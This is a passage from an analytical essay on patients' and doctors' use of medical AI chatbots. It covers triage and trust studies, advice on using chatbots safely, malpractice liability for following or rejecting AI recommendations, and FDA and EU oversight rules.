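The three models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer models and human users. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but a lack of it was not the main problem in the study. A model could make up for an incomplete account by asking questions, but newer models still often fail to do so. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models patients' stories in stages and classified each reply by the action it recommended. When the right action was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies did so, even though the models had instructions to be brief, safe and clear about the next step.

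That figure probably understates how often the models asked questions, because each reply received only one label. In one example, a user felt dizzy, and ChatGPT-5.5 gave home remedies and then a long list of reasons to call an ambulance before asking any questions. All of it was relevant, but a dizzy person might well stop reading before reaching the questions.

### Why a wrong answer is hard to spot

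A patient who can't check the medical content of an answer has to rely on her impression of it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how reliable such impressions are in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They used 150 questions that people had sent to doctors on an online forum. GPT-3, an early LLM, answered the same questions, and four physicians rated its answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people then judged a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them.

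| Participants' judgement | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The differences in willingness to follow the advice were not statistically significant. DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) emphasises the comparison with doctors, but the doctors' answers were forum posts, some with typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate AI answers matters more for patients. Participants rated inaccurate answers only 0.2 points less trustworthy than accurate ones, so their impressions gave them almost no protection against bad advice.

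One question was whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual treatment is a tube that drains the air. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". To a reader without medical knowledge, GPT-3's answer looks cautious rather than wrong.

Participants only imagined being the patient, and current models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3. But newer models also write better, so there is little reason to think their remaining mistakes are easier to notice. People seem unaware that such mistakes are hard to spot. A later KFF poll found that most people who use AI for health information are confident they can tell true information from false.

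### When the chatbot and the doctor agree

Many people check a chatbot's answer by seeing whether their doctor agrees. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had used AI to interpret symptoms and surveyed 546 others. Interviewees often treated agreement between the chatbot and their doctor as independent confirmation. Survey respondents who reported more agreement, or who said AI had helped them understand their doctor's reasoning, also reported more trust in physicians.

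This is some evidence against the fear that chatbots turn patients against doctors, but the survey cannot show that agreement caused the trust. People with a favourable view of medical advice in general may have rated everything highly. The AI consultation and the doctor's visit could also have been about different illnesses.

A chatbot's agreement with a doctor is weaker confirmation than it feels, because both may be working from the same incomplete account. Suppose there are two possible treatments, and 20 of 100 patients leave out a fact that changes which one is right. The chatbot and the doctor both choose wrongly for those 20. For the other 80, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The doctor is then right for 72% of all patients. When the chatbot agrees with her, she is right only about 76% of the time. That figure would be 87% if all their mistakes were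 unrelated.

A doctor who examines the patient and asks good questions will recover some of the missing facts, which makes her agreement worth more. The patient can make this harder without meaning to. If a chatbot has convinced him that his stomach pain comes from his diet, he may describe his meals in detail and forget to mention the painkillers he takes every day. Many interviewees also hid their use of AI for fear of seeming to distrust their doctors, so the doctors could not know what had shaped their accounts. Those who did mention it generally said their doctors responded well.

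### Tests of urgency and medication advice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 vignettes, each in 16 variants. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within a day or two when the patient should have gone to an emergency department at once.

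That figure comes from only four vignettes, which covered a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot made no such error in 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other classic emergencies. It seems to recognise classic emergencies but can miss one that is still developing.

The rate also depends on how researchers ask the question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four vignettes to six general-purpose models. The models understated the urgency in 17% of responses when they had to pick a letter, as in the original test, and in 50% when they answered patient-style messages in their own words. But in all the errors in the free-text answers, the models advised seeing a doctor that same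 day, which is much less dangerous than advising a two-day wait. Neither study shows how often chatbots miss emergencies in real use.

Two other results from Ramaswamy and colleagues are more useful to a patient. In borderline cases, adding a comment from friends or family that played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%, although nearly all the advice stayed within acceptable limits. When a 27-year-old mentioned thoughts of taking a lot of pills, all 16 responses included a link to a crisis line, but none did when the same message also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

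Newer models are not reliably better at judging urgency. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 real cases from people who had asked for help online. Accuracy did not improve overall with newer releases, and the best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was wrong in 217 of 450 responses, and its advice was too cautious in 216 of those. But only two of the cases were emergencies, so the study provides little evidence about how often the models miss them. In a study of questions about breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency of 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1.

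There are fewer tests of medication advice. In a 2025 evaluation mentioned in Flux Magazine, only 19% of AI answers to questions about drugs were completely accurate. A partly accurate answer may be harmless, but it could cause harm if it gets the dose wrong.

### Harm, and people with no doctor to ask

Few published cases link an injury to a chatbot's advice. American doctors described the best-known case in 2025. A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and spent three weeks there with bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

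The small number of reported cases of harm is weak evidence that chatbot advice is safe. A patient who delays care after a chatbot reassures them may never mention it to the doctors who eventually treat them. In West Health's survey, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe, but that figure leaves out users who received unsafe advice and didn't notice.

However, about one in five users in KFF's poll gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking AI, and a similar share had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. For these users, a chatbot should be compared with what they would otherwise do. If they would otherwise search the web, Bean and colleagues' results suggest that a 2024 chatbot would not have helped them decide better. If they would otherwise ignore the problem, a chatbot may do real good. Some of Ding and Wang's interviewees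 who tended to avoid hospitals said that using AI had persuaded them to go.

A chatbot can also show people options they didn't know they had. One interviewee with recurrent gum disease learned from AI that rinsing out the infected area might relieve his pain. When his dentist proposed pulling the tooth, he asked to try rinsing first, and the dentist agreed. This is a good use of a chatbot because the dentist could still have said no.

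People without a doctor most need help deciding whether a visit is worth the money, and overcautious advice costs them most here because an unnecessary trip to an emergency department could use up a month's rent. Still, someone who can't afford a doctor can often ask a pharmacist for free, and many insurers and health services run free nurse lines. The case for relying on a chatbot alone is strongest for minor problems at hours when nobody else is available.

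### A procedure for patients

The woman with dizziness could use a chatbot fairly safely as follows:

1. Rule out an emergency first. Chest pain, trouble breathing, fainting, weakness on one side, sudden trouble speaking or a sudden, severe headache calls for an ambulance. Anyone thinking about suicide should contact a crisis line or emergency services, whether or not the chatbot suggests it.
2. Write down the whole story and send it in one message. Include age, pregnancy, illnesses, allergies, every medicine and its dose, when the problem began, how suddenly, and anything else that has changed. Leave out other people's reassurance. She might write: "I'm 58 and take 20 mg of lisinopril every morning for high blood pressure, and no other medicines. For three days I've felt dizzy when I stand up. I've also had diarrhoea since Monday. My blood pressure is 96 over 60, and it's usually about 130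 over 80."
3. Ask what else the chatbot needs to know before it gives advice, and answer those questions. Then ask which symptoms would make the advice unsafe.
4. Ask again in a new conversation, with different wording. If the answers differ, follow the more urgent one. Kopka and colleagues found that choosing the least urgent of ten answers slightly improved accuracy, but with only two emergencies among their cases, that would be a dangerous rule for a patient. In a survey reported in Independent en Español's *¿Qué le preguntan los estadounidenses a la IA sobre su salud?*, 53% had reworded a health question because they disliked the first answer.
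5. Without a clinician, try only things that are low-risk, easy to stop and consistent with the package label, such as resting, standing up slowly or using a saline nasal spray. Set a time limit, and get help sooner if the problem gets worse. Even common medicines need a check against other drugs and illnesses. Ibuprofen, for example, could damage this woman's kidneys while she is dehydrated and taking lisinopril.
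6. Speak to a doctor or pharmacist before stopping a prescribed drug, changing its dose, taking leftover or borrowed medicine, or replacing a treatment with a supplement. Stopping some heart drugs suddenly can cause a heart attack. A doctor may well tell this woman to pause lisinopril until she recovers, but may also want to test her kidneys, so she should call before her next tablet is due. If her face or tongue swells, she should take no more of it and call an ambulance.
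7. Never let a reassuring answer delay care that seemed necessary before asking. If the chatbot recommends urgent care and the reason is unclear, call a nurse line straight away, or go if nobody answers.
8. At the appointment, describe the symptoms first and show the doctor the conversation afterwards, so that she can form her own opinion before she reads the chatbot's.

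## Who answers for harm when a recommendation is followed or rejected

When the woman with dizziness shows her doctor the chatbot's advice, the doctor has to decide what to do with it and takes on much of the legal risk. A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must show that the doctor owed him a duty of care and injured him by breaching it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that American and German law share this framework. A doctor breaches her duty when she falls short of the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances.

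### The four cases in negligence law

In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen analyzed eight scenarios in *JAMA*. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports their conclusion that a doctor faces liability only if she departs from the standard of care and an injury results. The table shows how this rule applies to the four possible cases, assuming that only the wrong treatment causes injury and that a doctor who rejects unusual advice gives the standard treatment instead.

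| Case | Software recommended standard treatment | Software recommended unusual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |
| Right advice, rejected | Injury, doctor liable | Injury, doctor not liable |
| Wrong advice, followed | Injury, doctor not liable | Injury, doctor liable |
| Wrong advice, rejected | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |

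Suppose the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug is 900 mg every three weeks, and software recommends 4,500 mg for a woman with ovarian cancer. If the doctor gives 4,500 mg and it harms her, the doctor is liable despite the software's advice. If the doctor gives 900 mg, the doctor is not liable, even if 4,500 mg would have saved her. Liability therefore depends on whether the doctor gave the standard treatment, regardless of whether the advice was right. Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest way to use medical AI is to confirm decisions doctors would make anyway, which wastes much of its value.

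The right-hand column would change if following a well-tested system became part of the standard of care. Doctors could then be liable for rejecting unusual advice that was correct, and could be protected if they followed unusual advice that was wrong. HealthExec reports that Price and colleagues expected doctors to gain this protection well before they faced the new liability. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that doctors could even be negligent for not using AI that would have prevented an error. According to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, European medicine has not yet developed a professional standard for using AI.

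Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that a doctor who fails to ask patients about their use of AI could one day be in breach of the standard of care. American accreditation rules already expect clinicians to ask what a patient is taking, but that question can miss a drug the patient has stopped on a chatbot's advice. In a survey they cite of nearly 1,700 American doctors, 29% had never had a patient mention using AI. Asking takes a few seconds, so it seems worth doing whether or not a court requires it.

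### How mock jurors judge doctors

In the United States, lay jurors often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. Many lawsuits settle before a verdict, but the likely verdict affects the settlement. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) analyses 1,356 responses from American adults to the chemotherapy example. Each participant read one of four versions, all ending in harm, and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

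Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

| Decision that harmed the patient | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
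| Followed unusual advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Rejected unusual advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

On Price and colleagues' analysis, a doctor who follows unusual AI advice should face greater liability than one who rejects it. The Americans in 2020 instead judged the doctor who followed it more favorably, and the three later groups' judgments showed no significant difference between the two doctors. Both research teams conclude that the law may be less of a deterrent to using AI than scholars had feared.

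That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiments are weak evidence about real trials. Participants read a short account of one cancer case and heard no expert witnesses. Every patient was harmed, so the doctors who rejected advice had rejected correct advice, and hindsight may explain part of their lower ratings. The penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points in the first American sample to 0.7 in the second. This may not reflect a change in attitudes, because the researchers changed the wording of the question and excluded many participants who failed checks.

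A 2025 study in *NEJM AI* found that an AI's results can greatly affect how people judge radiologists, although it concerned missed diagnoses rather than treatment. More than 1,300 people considered cases in which a radiologist had overlooked a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the results for the brain bleed. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the account mentioned no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When the AI had missed it and participants were told how often its all-clear results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient.

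It is fair to blame a doctor who dismissed a correct warning more than one who received no warning. How much more depends on what share of the warnings she gets are false. If nine in ten are false, dismissing one may be quite ordinary, but jurors can't know that unless someone tells them how often the warnings are wrong.

How a doctor uses the software also affects whether jurors blame her. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a follow-up study with 282 participants, nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 53% for one who had read it twice, according to Penn State. A doctor who records her own treatment plan before seeing the software's may gain similar protection, but nobody seems to have tested this.

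There are few verdicts on medical AI. In September 2026, Tacconelli and colleagues still described the number of negligence cases involving it as insufficient. Neel Guha of Stanford and a colleague examined 51 malpractice cases involving AI or other software, but Stacey Kusterbeck reports that most concerned defective or malfunctioning software. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no widely reported ruling on a clinician who followed or rejected an AI system's treatment advice.

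### How fear of a lawsuit changes treatment

Doctors have to act before courts settle these questions, and their guesses about the law can affect patients. Suppose software recommends an unusual treatment for 100 patients. That treatment is right for 60 of them, and the standard treatment is right for the other 40. If the law protects only standard treatment, a doctor who gives it to everyone harms 60 patients but risks no lawsuits. If she follows the software, she harms 40 patients and any of them could sue, so the law gives her a reason to choose the option that harms 20 more people.

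A rule that punished overrides would cause the opposite problem. In the earlier example, a doctor overrode six bad recommendations and four good ones, which left 8 patients in 100 with the worse treatment. If she had followed every recommendation, 10 would have received it. Yet under such a rule, she could be sued for each of her four mistaken overrides, but would risk no lawsuits if she followed every recommendation.

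Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed. If a doctor is nearly certain that a recommended dose is dangerous, rejecting it protects both her patient and herself. The law is most likely to distort her decision when she has moderate doubts.

It would be fairer to judge a doctor by whether she had good reasons for her decision when she made it than by the outcome. Those reasons might include the system's record with similar patients or a fact the system lacked. Etkin and Joralemon advise doctors to write down why they accept or reject a recommendation. A court could then use those notes and the system's error rates to assess the decision.

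### Hospitals and developers

An injured patient may also have a claim against the company that made the software. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, American drug and device makers can usually meet their duty to warn patients about risks by warning the doctor. Etkin and Joralemon think the same doctrine may shield developers whose software advises a clinician. But the doctrine assumes that the doctor can evaluate the risks. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* objects that when an LLM invents convincing evidence, the developer is better placed than the doctor to detect the failure.

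Contracts can shift more of the risk onto clinicians. A lawyer told Medical Economics (2026) that many software contracts require a physician to sign off on recommendations and include broad disclaimers of liability. Such a contract can determine whether the hospital or the company pays, but it normally can't remove the rights of a patient who never agreed to it. Patients who use a service directly often accept its terms, as Doctronic's customers in Utah did.

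The learned intermediary doctrine does not protect the developer when a chatbot advises a patient directly, because no doctor passes on the advice. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed claims against Character Technologies to proceed on the basis that a chatbot can be a product with a defective design, despite disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The case is a limited guide to liability for medical advice because it did not concern medical treatment and settled in January 2026, before an appeal court could consider it.

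In July 2026, Scott Winters sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a near-fatal clot in his lung, according to CBS News' *USA* (2026). EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports that the chatbot first told him to see a physician but, according to the lawsuit, later dropped that warning and suggested specific drugs. If that is true, the early warning should count for little, because a patient will reasonably act on the later, more specific advice.

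European law is also moving towards holding developers responsible. *Beyond Automation* notes that the EU's product liability rules now cover software, including AI, although their effect will depend on how each country implements them. A patient may have a claim for a defective product even if the doctor was not careless.

For software used in hospitals, Price and Cohen, in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, propose making the hospital broadly liable for negligent injuries within its system. Their main reason is that the same software can perform very differently from place to place, and a hospital can test and adapt it locally. Liability would shift to the developer if it withheld the information needed to do that. This is a good proposal because the hospital, unlike the individual doctor, chooses the system and its alerts and decides how much time doctors have to review them. A small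 clinic that can't test software would need a different arrangement.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* proposes compensating patients without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. It argues that clinicians are very unlikely to catch most AI errors in daily practice, and that patients may struggle to show whether the data or the system caused an error. Such a scheme would compensate patients more reliably, but it would give hospitals and developers less reason to prevent errors unless they had to pay more into it when their systems caused more harm.

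### What American and European regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates some decision support software as medical devices and leaves the rest alone. In non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, the FDA (2026) explains the four conditions in American law that software must meet to fall outside the definition of a device:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings or continuous glucose readings.
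2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients does not qualify.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how they built and tested the software and which data they used. The software should also flag missing or unexpected information about the patient. The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation properly. The AI Clinician would therefore probably count as a device, since it gives advice about patients in shock.

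The 2026 revision also loosened the rule on software that gives a single recommendation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that in its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected software to offer more than one option. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that offers only one, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of the FDA's examples is a program that names a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes that the agency does not say how it will judge when only one option is appropriate.

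The fourth condition requires that clinicians be able to review the advice, but not that they catch its errors. The FDA discusses automation bias mostly as a problem that time pressure makes worse. But in the antidepressant experiment, which involved no emergency, clinicians did worst when wrong advice came with supporting facts. Similar software could show its reasons, meet the condition and still mislead clinicians. It would also reach them without FDA review, leaving them as the main safeguard.

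The European Union's AI Act addresses the problem more openly. Its rule on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The Act also names automation bias and requires that they be able to "remain aware" of it.

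Taylor Wessing explains that the Act treats most AI-based medical devices, including decision support, as high-risk because an outside body has to assess them. But an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duty until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the rule for requiring only awareness of the bias. They also point out that it places this duty on developers, although over-reliance occurs where people use the system and depends partly on how their organisation works. A separate article of the Act does require organisations using these systems to assign oversight to competent people. Enforcement will also be difficult, because proving over-reliance may require knowing what the right decision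 was.

Their first criticism fits the medical evidence, since planted errors misled even the doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in AI. Yet the Act says people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and regulators could enforce that requirement by making developers test it. Developers would plant realistic errors in the advice, have ordinary users review it under normal time pressure, and publish how many errors the users caught and how much good advice they rejected. The FDA could ask for the same evidence under its fourth condition, since it already says some developers may need to test how people use their software.

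### Blame for an error nobody could have caught

A court can hold a doctor liable without settling whether she deserves blame. In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Ibrahim Habli, Tom Lawton and Zoe Porter consider moral rather than legal responsibility. They start from two conditions that many philosophers accept and that date back to Aristotle. To be responsible for an action, a person must have had enough control over it and understood enough about it and its likely consequences. Someone who fails either condition has an excuse, unless she failed it through her own recklessness or negligence.

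Habli and colleagues apply these conditions to the AI Clinician. A doctor who starts the recommended vasopressor makes the final choice, and they accept that she meets both conditions for it. But she has no control over how the software turns a patient's measurements into a dose, and she can't be sure the result reflects what she is trying to achieve. The developers are in a similar position, because they can't specify in advance everything that matters in treating sepsis, and the best treatment keeps changing. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved fully meets the traditional conditions for the system's decisions. They want to revise the idea of responsibility and include developers and safety engineers when judging who is accountable.

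*Beyond Automation* suggests a reply, though it does not address them directly. It holds that responsibility can be "distributed without becoming dissolved", so each person can answer for their own part. The doctor's part is the decision to rely on the system. She can make that decision well or badly without understanding the algorithm, just as she can prescribe lithium responsibly without knowing how it works.

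Suppose three doctors follow the same wrong recommendation to give more fluid:

- The first uses a system that has done well in trials with similar patients. She examines her patient, checks for facts the software lacks and finds no reason for doubt. She is not to blame.
- The second could have seen that her patient was already swollen with fluid, but she didn't look. She is to blame because an ordinary check would have revealed the error.
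- The third had no way of detecting the error at the bedside, but she knew that nobody had tested the system on patients. She is to blame for relying on it without good grounds. If her hospital told her to use it, the hospital shares the blame and may deserve most of it.

The traditional conditions can handle all three cases, since ignorance due to negligence is already no excuse under them. This makes the reply more convincing than the claim that the idea of responsibility needs revising. But Habli and colleagues are right that judging only the doctor leaves out people whose choices made the error likely. Even the attentive specialists in the simulated ward would have let about one unsafe dose in six go ahead. A hospital that knows its reviewers miss errors at that rate can't fairly treat each missed error as a personal failing, or rely on the reviewers' signatures as its only protection.

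Sometimes a patient is harmed even though everyone acted well, as can happen with a rare side effect of a good drug. Nobody deserves blame, but the first doctor still owes her patient an honest account of what happened. She should also report the error so that the developers can look for other patients it could affect.
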